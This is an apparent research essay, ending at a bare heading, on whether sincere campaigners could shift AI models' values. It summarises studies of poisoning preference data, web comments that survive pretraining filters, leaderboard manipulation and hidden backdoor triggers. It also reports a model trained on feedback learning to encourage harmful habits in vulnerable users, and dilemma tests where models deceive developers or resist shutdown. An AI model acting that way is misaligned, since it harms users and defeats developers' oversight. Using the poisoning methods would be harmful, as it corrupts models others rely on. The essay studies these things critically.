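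Ordinary disagreement among raters does surprisingly little damage. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. A reward model trained on all the labels, including contradictory ones, matched the annotators' unanimous verdicts 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for one trained only on unanimous labels. Errors in different directions tend to cancel out, but a campaign's ratings don't because they all push the same way.

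### One user with a false claim

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised for the ICLR 2026 conference) examines how much harm one ordinary user could do with only prompts and votes. The simulated attacker words a request so that the model gives a false answer about half the time, and upvotes the false answer when it appears. The researchers mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO, a method that learns from individual likes and dislikes. They cross-checked their results on a second small model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

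Before training, the model chose one false claim, about an invented animal, in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose the claim in 51 or 65 percent, depending on how the attacker had worded the request. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such tests would have missed the attack.

With false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 percent. It was still 73 percent when the researchers mixed 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, and they concluded that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the whole. The ordinary examples came from a general-purpose dataset and, the researchers suggest, had little bearing on the attacker's claim. The attacker therefore had almost no opposition on that topic. This is consistent with the example of the hen, in which the share decides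 the outcome, because the share that matters is the share of ratings on the topic.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to compose its own answer. The model didn't repeat the false claims about the animal or the markets in its own words after training on up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40 percent of them malicious. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it did so in 16 percent of answers. Code was an exception. After the standard 200 malicious examples, the model used an insecure setting in 60 percent of its programs. The researchers suspect that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact.

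The training method mattered too. Models trained with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, gave the false claim in about 11 percent of multiple-choice answers and 5 percent of open-ended ones. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but 11 percent is far below KTO's 51 percent. They tested only small models and a few claims, and could not examine the safeguards of commercial services. Their results show that a few hundred consistent ratings can change which answer a small model picks from a list, but do not establish that one person could rewrite ChatGPT.

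### Rating only what the model says unprompted

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* supplies the false statement and then approves it. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker with more control, who also writes the answers and inserts finished preference pairs into the training data. When such pairs made up 1 to 5 percent of the data, the reward model preferred answers that praised or criticised a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola, 80 to 95 percent of the time. In most experiments, one round of further training doubled the frequency of such answers.

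People who follow Constance Li's advice to use the thumbs buttons have less control, because they rate whatever the chatbot says. If 500 people each ask once and the chatbot mentions the hen's welfare in one answer out of 50, they will see about ten answers to reward and 490 to mark down. The developer learns from a thumbs-down that an answer was bad, but not which answer would have been better. Users have nothing to reward if the chatbot never mentions welfare, and their approval changes little if it always does. Ratings have the most effect when the model gives each kind of answer about half the time, which is why Hillel and colleagues' attacker aims for that split.

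In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions about contested subjects, such as abortion and immigration, throughout post-training. The models acquired most of their stances while learning to imitate example answers. Further training on two popular preference datasets usually changed those stances little, although one method raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 27 percentage points. In most of the datasets' answer pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in style, length or tone, but hardly at all in values.

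The researchers then generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. A small Llama model already leaned toward supporting immigration, and when the training data favoured support, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 53 percentage points. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposing immigration. PPO, a method that uses a reward model and penalises drift from the starting version, hardly moved the model in either direction until the researchers weakened the penalty.

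Campaigners who rate unprompted answers will seldom see two that differ clearly in values, so their ratings probably resemble the popular datasets more than the specially constructed one. They are most likely to succeed at strengthening a view the chatbot already expresses fairly often.

Even then, the model may change its behaviour only towards people like the raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when they were only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. In another experiment, it learned to agree with whatever political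 opinion a question implied. An animal advocate's conversations also contain plenty of clues, so a chatbot trained on that advocate's ratings might learn to defend hens when it talks to advocates but still answer everyone else's recipe requests as before.

### Honest votes on selected questions

A group can gain influence by choosing which questions it asks, even if it reports every preference honestly. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using more than 100,000 public votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model one score based on votes about all kinds of questions.

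For each of 55 models, the researchers looked for a language in which it did unusually well, and added copies of real votes on prompts in that language. One model, Reka Core, rose from 33rd place to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and a small Llama model rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. The biggest gains took up to 10,000 extra votes, about a tenth of the dataset, but some models changed rank with as few as 500. A sudden increase in Hungarian prompts would be easy to spot, but models still rose by up to 14 places when the researchers instead selected prompts by whether they called for creativity, mathematics or specialist knowledge.

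Dishonest voting was only slightly more powerful than honest voting on selected questions. A simple strategy of voting for the favoured model, and for the weaker model in every other contest, also gained up to 15 places, and a more laborious strategy gained up to 20. Dishonest voters also have to work out which unnamed model wrote which answer, which honest voters don't need to do.

The weakness comes from averaging. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula amounts to a Borda count, an election method in which a candidate earns a point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Every vote counts equally, whatever the question, so the mix of questions determines which strengths matter.

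Animal advocates could do this openly by asking about farming, fishing and pets and voting for the answers they honestly prefer. This would raise the ranking of models that show more concern for animals, but it would change a model's weights only if a developer trained on the votes or adjusted the model to climb the ranking. The number of votes needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so an effect that took 500 votes in the experiment might take about 25,000 there. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to move a live ranking.

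As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that asking many questions about one subject doesn't increase its influence. But a rarely discussed subject would then count as much as a popular one, and a small campaign could supply most of the votes on the rare subject.

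## How far can text published on the web move a model's values?

Campaigners who publish text choose the words themselves, while those who rate answers must wait for a chatbot to write something worth rewarding. But the published text has to enter a training set, influence the model despite the trillions of other words there, and still have an effect after post-training. Researchers have changed models' choices a great deal with text alone, but they put it into the training set themselves, in large amounts or near the end of training. Volunteers who post an essay control neither the amount nor the timing.

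### From a web page to a training set

Suppose an advocate publishes an essay about hens on her own website and repeats its argument in a comment on a stranger's recipe. Before a model can train on either text, a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, must collect the page it appears on. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts at more than 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media. Many other sites block crawlers.

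Software then extracts the main text of each page, leaving out menus and other clutter. The developer removes duplicates and applies filters. Some filters are simple rules about length or repetition, and others are small models that score how well written or educational a page seems. Finally, the developer decides how much weight each source gets. If Wikipedia gets triple weight, the model trains on each article three times.

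Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much inserted text survives this process. They considered a hostile attacker who posts comments with bots, but the filters would treat a sincere comment the same way. To avoid spamming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages from Common Crawl with their own text. They then ran the pages through the public tools behind Dolma 3, a training set for open models.

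| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The final figure is larger than it looks, because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. It is also too low for the advocate, because she would not pick pages at random. If she chooses only pages that accept comments, about 4 percent of her comments get through. If those pages are also in English, the figure is closer to 10 percent, assuming that English pages pass the remaining steps about as often as other pages.

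These filters evaluate the whole page, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters also did not check facts, and a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed. Removing duplicates made no difference either, because the software compared entire documents. It would probably miss the same comment posted under a thousand different articles.

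Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, an ordinary opinion, that one company was better than another, survived in 65 percent of documents, while strings of random characters, which some attacks rely on, survived in about 1 percent. Online advertisements seem to be useless to campaigners, because crawlers don't capture their text.

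The estimates come from one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Some detected comment sections may also be closed to newcomers. Fewer than a quarter of those the researchers catalogued accepted comments without an account.

### How much survives post-training

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text changes a model trained on it. They pretrained five small models, mixing in short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement praising the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so half the time.

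Next, they gave the models a simple form of post-training on example conversations unrelated to the companies. The table shows the increase in preference for the favoured company, in percentage points, when the inserted text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, or weights.

| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training |
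|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The inserted text affected models of every size about equally before post-training, but larger models kept much less of the effect afterwards than smaller ones. The text in these runs was formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels to make it more like ordinary web prose, the largest model's preference rose by 18.2 points before post-training, but the increase disappeared afterwards.

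Much smaller amounts also worked at first. At 0.001 percent of the tokens, the largest model's preference rose by 11.2 points, of which 2.3 remained after post-training. That was still about half a million tokens, drawn from only 40 short exchanges, so each exchange must have appeared some 200 times and had far more influence than an essay that appears once.

The trend is discouraging for campaigners, but the largest of these models is much smaller than commercial models, and a preference for Citroën barely counts as a value.

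### Five billion tokens about well-behaved AI

Geodesic Research, the group that had agreed to test Aaron's stories, ran a much larger experiment on something closer to values. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. The researchers then gave each model thousands of invented dilemmas with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI deceived its developers, resisted being shut down, or otherwise acted against their intentions.

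In one dilemma, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' written goals, or to the model's own goals while fooling the people who check it. An ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 45 percent of cases.

The researchers then had other language models write millions of articles, stories, lecture transcripts and similar documents in which an AI faces such a choice and does the right thing. They added 5 billion tokens of this text to 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 500 million to the 50 billion tokens used in midtraining, about 1 percent of each. The resulting model chose the misaligned action only 9 percent of the time.

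The test was close to the training material, since the researchers had generated about 2,800 good examples for each of 2,671 test dilemmas. When they posted *Alignment Pretraining* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that this resemblance might explain much of the effect. The researchers had also set aside 1,503 dilemmas, based on a textbook, for which they wrote no documents. On these the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the textbook dilemmas concern the same kinds of danger, and the models differed little on broad personality tests. The documents seem to have taught the model how an AI behaves in a certain type of crisis, and perhaps little else.

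The effect outlasted post-training, though it shrank. The researchers also tried adding text only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the very end, where it made up half of one billion tokens. These are the rates of misaligned choices without a special system prompt:

| Added text about well-behaved AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
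| 5.5 billion tokens, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| 500 million tokens, in midtraining | 6% | 24% |
| 500 million tokens, in a final stage | 1% | 15% |

Adding half a billion tokens at the end therefore worked nearly as well as spreading eleven times as many throughout. With a system prompt instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate after post-training was 34 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the one trained on good examples throughout.

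Text about badly behaved AI had a less predictable effect. Adding it throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent but made no difference on the textbook dilemmas. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 27 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. Yet when the same kind of text was added only in midtraining or at the end, the rate after post-training was about 45 percent. A campaign's text could therefore help or harm its cause depending on when it is added to training, which campaigners can't control.

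Tice and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Their post-training left out several kinds of reinforcement learning that large companies use, so they could not say whether the effect would persist after such training.

### Why the novels did worse

Tice and colleagues also tested Aaron's novels, a collection of 5,219 texts and 881 million tokens. They added the novels in midtraining to a model whose other data contained little discussion of AI. The novels did much worse than the purpose-written documents, and the researchers reported a negative result for training on stories.

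They offered several possible reasons. Novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, and the helpful AI is often a minor character. Huckleberry Finn's AI companion also never has to decide whether to deceive its developers, so a model of this size may not connect the companion's kindness on a raft with the dilemmas in the test. The purpose-written documents were more direct and resembled the test.

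The project's second collection, the stories about a kindly being, did somewhat better. It has about 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in settings such as ancient Egypt and the Great Depression. Geodesic trained a model on 28,872 of them and, as planned, told the model that it was the being. This model chose misaligned actions less often than a model trained on ordinary data. However, the researchers had also removed most other discussion of AI from its training data. The stories may account for only part of the improvement, because in the main experiment that removal alone had reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 45 to 31 percent.

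*Special Persona Training* describes its result as mildly positive, but concludes that dense, repetitive statements about how good the beings are seemed to work better than fiction. Its author became more pessimistic about stories as an efficient way to give an AI a character. The stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy, yet not repetitive enough to train a model well. The author suggested that the next experiment should resemble CocoMelon, a cartoon for toddlers.

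### Three thousand documents about animals

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which helped build the story-writing website, has tested a value that its supporters actually campaign for. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write about 3,000 documents and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on them. The documents imitate reports from research institutions and similar bodies. They describe concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions have and that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop, but they never tell the reader to care about animals.

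The researchers measured the result with 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning. Another language model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered the animals' interests and whether it suggested a less harmful alternative. The model trained on documents scored 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for a second copy trained on a similar number of questions with animal-friendly answers.

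Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies on ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the document-trained copy had lost most of its lead, scoring 48 percent to the other's 42. After 5,000, both scored 52 percent. Practice at answering questions seems to raise the score whatever the subject, since ordinary instruction training also raised an untouched base model's score from 10 percent to between 17 and 20.

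The gap between 77 and 40 percent is also a poor measure of what the documents added, because both copies had learned from animal-friendly material, the first from 27 times as many tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million). Another experiment in the same study gives a better comparison. A model trained on documents about urban density, made in the same way, scored 45 percent, and the model trained on animal documents scored 56. An 11-point gain is still substantial for so little text. The animal documents never mentioned humans, but they also made the model's answers about people more compassionate.

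The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the training documents and may have inflated some scores by rating prose like its own more highly. When the researchers had three models write documents from the same instructions, training on Gemini's documents produced a score of 47 percent, compared with 38 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37 percent for Grok 4 Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute the difference to the quality of Gemini's documents. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the judge against human experts.

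The effect that Tice and colleagues found survived far more post-training than this, about 2 million conversations followed by 260,000 preference pairs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents after the model had already been trained as an assistant. The amount of added text also differed, by a factor of about a thousand. The kind of post-training may matter too, since in one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments instruction training greatly reduced the model's compassion but reinforcement learning did not. A developer's post-training usually includes both.

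### 125 edits to Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. One supermarket's article, for example, gained a passage on the company's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027. Wikipedia is a promising place for a campaign because most AI developers train their models on it and many give it extra weight.

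*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 of the group's edits, on 115 pages. Gnauck belongs to the group. The paper concluded, based on three methods, that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle animal welfare.

One method, TrackStar, compares how training on a passage would change a model's weights with how training on a question would change them. If the changes are similar, the passage probably helps the model answer the question. The researchers applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with 36 of the volunteers' passages and 36 other passages from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' passages took 68 percent of the top five places, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they took 52 percent.

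For the second method, MAGIC, the researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They worked backwards through the training to estimate how much worse the model would predict each question's text without a given passage. In all five runs, each with the passages in a different order, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions came from the volunteers, compared with only four to six of the top ten for general questions. Passages with specific commitments and dates tended to rank highest, and brief statements of a politician's position ranked low.

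Finally, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on the volunteers' passages and another on the random ones, and measured each copy's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. On animal-welfare text, perplexity was 8.4 for the first copy, 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model. The researchers call this text held-out in their summary, meaning that the model had not trained on it. But according to their methods section, they tested each copy on the two sets of passages used for training, and any model gets better at predicting text it has trained on.

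These results don't fully support the conclusion. A passage about a supermarket's eggs is bound to help more with a question about those eggs than a random passage from Wikipedia. The researchers did not try welfare text by other writers, so the effect may not depend at all on the volunteers' choice of facts or wording. They also acknowledge that they measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot says.

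Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless claim that the 125 edits have already shaped how GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and other leading models treat animal welfare. They accept that an edit's influence shrinks as the training set grows, but estimate that it shrinks by a factor of only two to five. In part of the calculation, they compare a leading model's 15 trillion tokens with the one trillion on which they assume the small model was pretrained. They then divide the ratio by nine, because a developer might give Wikipedia triple weight and go through the data three times. This may count the same repetition twice, since giving a source more weight usually means repeating it.

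The larger problem is that the measured effects came from extra training on 236 passages, half of them written by the volunteers, and not from the small model's pretraining. If an edit averages 500 tokens and a leading model is trained on each one nine times, the edits supply about 560,000 of its 15 trillion tokens, or one in 27 million. That share is about 13 million times smaller than in the experiments. The effect may not shrink as much, because a large model can retain a fact that appears only a few times in its training text, but nothing in the experiments supports reducing it by a factor of only two to five.

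The researchers also argue that news reports, press releases and campaigners' own publications repeat the facts in the edits, which would reinforce them. That makes it more likely that a model learned about the supermarket's promise, but less likely that the volunteers' edits were necessary for this. An edit also cannot affect a model if the developer collected its training data before the edit was made, and the study gives no dates for the edits.

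Leading models have probably been trained on many of the edited pages. Some may give a fuller answer about a restaurant's eggs as a result, which would be an achievement for a few volunteers. But no one has tested whether the edits made any model value hens' welfare more.

### Assertive and descriptive writing

Campaigners can at least choose how they write. In a related experiment, researchers made 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, with the passages in each pair differing in one feature of style. For example, one passage might describe a moral duty to free an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, while the other described a protocol for removing it. The researchers trained two small base models on 100 passages at a time, then checked which of two prewritten answers each model assigned a higher probability. One answer favored the animals, and the other acknowledged their suffering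 but gave priority to something else, such as cost.

Compared with the matching passages, moral language, severe injuries, ongoing events and a story-like sequence all moved both models toward the animals' side. Hedging ("possibly", "appears to be") and detailed physical description moved both models the other way. The choice between first and third person made no clear difference. The researchers advise people who write for future models to assert a position instead of only describing a scene.

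The advice may be sound, but the test favoured it. The answers on the animals' side were more direct, while the others made a concession and then objected. Training on a hundred hedged passages may simply make a model assign a higher probability to qualified sentences. Most of the passages, including many of the assertive ones, also left the smaller model less favourable to animals than it was before training. The researchers suspect that training on a narrow set of short texts weakens a disposition the model had acquired from much broader reading.

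Assertive writing may also fail to reach the model. Constance Li warned that developers filter out propaganda, and a thousand essays full of moral certainty look more like propaganda than a dated note on a supermarket's egg policy does. Wikipedia volunteers could not write this way anyway, because they rely on factual edits that other editors will leave in place.

### The size of the dose

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens for training sets. The table compares the share each body of text had in its experiment with the share it would have in a large model's training set, assumed to contain 15 trillion tokens.

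| Text | Tokens | Share in the experiment | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' pretraining documents | 5 billion | 1% of pretraining | 0.03% |
| Hyperstition's novels | 881 million | 1.8% of midtraining | 0.006% |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents | 5.12 million | All of an added stage | 0.00003% |

To make up 1 percent of the larger training set, a campaign would need 150 billion tokens, or 1.5 million novels of 100,000 tokens each. Aaron's 5,000 novels average about 169,000 tokens each, so they would supply less than 1/170 of that amount. If only a tenth of the text survived filtering, the campaign would have to publish ten times as much.

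A large model may need less than 1 percent. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question, and some attacks take about the same number of documents whatever the size of the model. But those attacks usually train a model to respond to a strange phrase that appears nowhere else, while text about the moral standing of chickens competes with the recipes, farming manuals and restaurant reviews in the training set. As with ratings, a campaign has the best chance on a subject that few other people write about.

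Governments can publish on the necessary scale. In six studies, including pretraining experiments and tests of commercial chatbots, Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) found that state control of the media already influences what models say, through the training data. This is the best evidence that text on the open web can change commercial models without their developers intending it, but it concerns news organisations that publish year after year. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gathers 118 million articles from such outlets.

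Models are easier to influence in languages with little text online. State media account for as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could supply a larger share of the text in such a language. A few dozen sincere volunteers could do the same, although a developer that keeps only English pages would discard their work.

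### What only the developer can do

A developer can easily do several things that a campaign publishing on the open web cannot. It can exempt a small collection of documents from its data filters, repeat them, and save them for the end of training, when Tice and colleagues needed far less text. It can also adjust post-training so that the effect lasts, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh think may be necessary for documents like theirs.

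In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to play many characters in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training data.

This favours the plan to offer AI companies packets of selected stories over the plan to flood the web with essays. But a company that likes the idea doesn't need the campaigners to write the text. Tice and colleagues used other language models to produce about 11 billion tokens, more than twelve times the length of Aaron's collection, and could fit each document to the behaviour they wanted. Campaigners may therefore have more influence by persuading a developer that a model should have a certain value than by supplying the text to teach it.

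## How does a sincere campaign differ from data poisoning?

Training changes a model's weights in response to data, regardless of why someone supplied it. Suppose 500 people who are fond of hens give a thumbs-up to an answer that recommends keeping an old hen. The reward model would learn the same thing if a chicken-feed company paid 500 strangers to give that rating. The same is true of published text. Graf and colleagues imagine an attacker who can only use the web as any other reader or writer does, so an animal advocate who posts comments has the same powers.

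### Attackers and their goals

NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, defines a poisoning attack as an adversary's interference with a model during training. In data poisoning, the adversary does this by controlling part of the training data. NIST classifies attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One goal is to stop other people from getting reliable results from the system. Another, which NIST calls an integrity violation, is to make the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker.

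Some attacks also depend on concealment. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume the attacker wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so that ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. But NIST's general definition of poisoning doesn't require concealment, so an attack that is publicly announced still counts.

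NIST's definition is hard to apply because it refers to "intended objectives", which the developer chooses. Anthropic has written concern for animal welfare into Claude's constitution, so an essay about the suffering of hens pushes Claude towards an objective its developer already has. A company that wants only a cheerful cooking assistant could call the same essay an attack. Graf and colleagues' list of attackers' goals doesn't distinguish sincere campaigns from poisoning either, because it includes making a model give its users specific claims, narratives or recommendations, which most advocates would also like to do.

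For comparison with campaigns, a narrower definition of data poisoning is more useful, namely placing data in a training set to make the resulting model misbehave in a way its developer would reject. This leaves room for honest disagreement, since a developer may dislike a chatbot that brings up hens' welfare when asked for a recipe, without considering it broken. But there is no sharp line between an unwelcome opinion and misbehaviour, and the company that the campaigners want to influence decides which is which.

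Karan criticises the language of security research on similar grounds. Calling one side attackers and the other defenders implies that the system is good for everyone and worth defending, when it may be biased or serve goals its users don't share. He does not claim that all collective action is beneficial, and accepts that people could use his findings for worse purposes.

### The same act as users' leverage

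Researchers who study algorithmic collective action start from the users' interests. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) had in mind gig workers whose jobs depend on how a platform's software ranks and classifies them. One worker's data is too small a part of the training set to change the software, but a group can agree to alter its data. The researchers call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", though they acknowledge that the technical results overlap with research on poisoning. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) say the main conceptual difference is how the two fields regard a data point, which in collective action stands for a person who can join with others to influence a decision.

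In Hardt and colleagues' model, a fraction α of the population joins the group. Members add an agreed signal to their data, such as an invisible mark in a document, and attach the label they want. The firm then trains a classifier on a mixture of the members' data and everyone else's. The group's success rate, S, is the probability that the classifier gives the chosen label to a new document after someone adds the signal to it. It has a lower bound:

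S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, or an upper limit on that share. Δ is the largest amount by which another label's probability exceeds that of the group's label when the signal appears in ordinary data. ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one.

For a perfect classifier, ε is 0 and the bound simplifies to 1 − [(1 − α)/α]Δξ. This bound holds because, for each form the signal may take, the classifier picks the label that most often accompanies it in the training data. The group can lose on a form only if α times the form's frequency in members' data is no more than (1 − α)Δ times its frequency in ordinary data. The losing forms together make up at most ξ of ordinary data, so they make up at most [(1 − α)/α]Δξ of members' data, and the group wins on the rest.

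Suppose 1 percent of people join, the classifier is perfect, and Δ is 1, the least favourable value. Then (1 − α)/α is 99. The table compares a signal that appears in 0.1 percent of ordinary data with one that appears in 10 percent.

| | Rare signal | Common signal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary data with the signal | 0.1% | 10% |
| Members using it, per million people | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other people using it, per million | 990 | 99,000 |
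| Result of the formula | 0.901 | −8.9 |
| Guaranteed success | 90.1% | None |
| Group size that guarantees 90% success | About 1% | 50% |

Members outnumber other users of the rare signal by ten to one, but other users of the common signal outnumber members by about the same ratio. A negative result means only that the theorem gives no guarantee, so the group could still succeed. Its chances are better if ordinary data is almost evenly divided between the labels. If Δ is 0.01 instead of 1, the guarantee for the common signal rises to 90.1 percent.

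A hidden trigger is the extreme case of a rare signal. If it never appears in ordinary data, ξ is zero and the bound guarantees complete success for a group of any size. Real classifiers are imperfect and need multiple examples to learn the trigger, but no one else's data contradicts those examples.

Campaigners who want to change what a chatbot says about hens must change its answers to ordinary questions about chickens, so they can't choose an obscure signal as a data poisoner can. Published chicken recipes already supply data that favors the opposite view. To change the usual answer, the campaigners must outweigh that existing text or find a question on which it is nearly evenly divided.

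The bound applies to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can only suggest what to expect from a chatbot. A group also seldom knows ξ or Δ. Gauthier and colleagues propose that members pool their data to estimate such quantities before they take any risk. Larger groups make better estimates, and 1 percent of a large platform's users is more people than 1 percent of a small platform's, so the researchers suggest that large platforms may be more vulnerable.

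### Marked résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. Members of a coordinated group inserted a small, otherwise unused dash after every 20 words of their résumés and changed the label to the one they wanted. Fewer than 125 altered résumés among 25,000 were enough to control the model's predictions for new résumés that contained the dash.

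The group needed more members when they could change the text but not the label. Only people who already had the desired label inserted the dash, and about 10 percent of them had to take part. That got the desired skill onto the model's list, but not consistently in first place. When the researchers replaced some of the labels in the training data with random ones, success rose sharply because the evidence against the group's pattern was weaker. The model also became easier to control the longer it trained.

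The dash is effectively a backdoor trigger. People who read the résumés may not notice it, it has nothing to do with anyone's skills, and the model responds to it as the group intended. An employer who relies on the model might hire a database administrator who has never done that work. The employer is equally misled whether the group's members are exploited workers or fraudsters.

Hardt and colleagues also consider why anyone would join. Suppose c is the burden of taking part and γ is the fraction of the group's benefit that people still get if they stay out. A self-interested person joins only if the group's success exceeds c/(1 − γ). Marking a résumé can be worthwhile because the mark helps only those who use it. If campaigners make a chatbot kinder about hens, all its users get the new version, so γ is close to 1 and self-interest gives almost nobody a reason to help. Such a campaign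 needs participants who care about hens or are paid to take part.

### Careless members and rival groups

The original bound assumes that all members follow the plan exactly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes. In one version, 0.5 percent of people took part, and some used the wrong character and attached a random label. As the share who did so increased, the group's success fell from nearly 100 percent to under 60 percent. Mistakes in the text alone did much less harm to a group of that size.

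A smaller, more careful group could do better than a larger one. A group making up 0.25 percent of the population, in which one member in ten made mistakes, beat a group of 0.5 percent in which four in ten did. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions (0.3 percent of the population, compared with 0.225 percent), so its careless members probably hurt the campaign by attaching random labels to text that the model could not easily distinguish from the real signal.

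In a rating campaign, a thumbs up or thumbs down is the label. A supporter who asks about ducks instead of hens probably does the campaign little damage, but one who gives a thumbs down to an answer that other supporters reward works against them. Constance Li's audience had no agreed rule for which answers to reward.

Separate groups can also interfere with each other. In Karan's experiments with two groups, each could control the classifier almost every time when it acted alone. When both acted at once, success fell to nearly 25 percent in the worst cases. Groups can clash even when they use different characters and want different labels. In one pairing, the software that divides text into tokens treated two rare characters as identical, so the model was trained to link the same signal to two different labels. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. Groups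 that wanted the same label lost little by using different characters, which suggests that two animal charities don't need to agree on their wording.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to any number of groups. Under its bound, for each form of the signal, another group's data helps a group if it carries the same label and hurts if it carries a different one. A group can calculate its guarantee knowing only a little about the others. The researchers checked the bound on classifiers trained on synthetic data and US census data.

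### Why 250 documents can install a trigger

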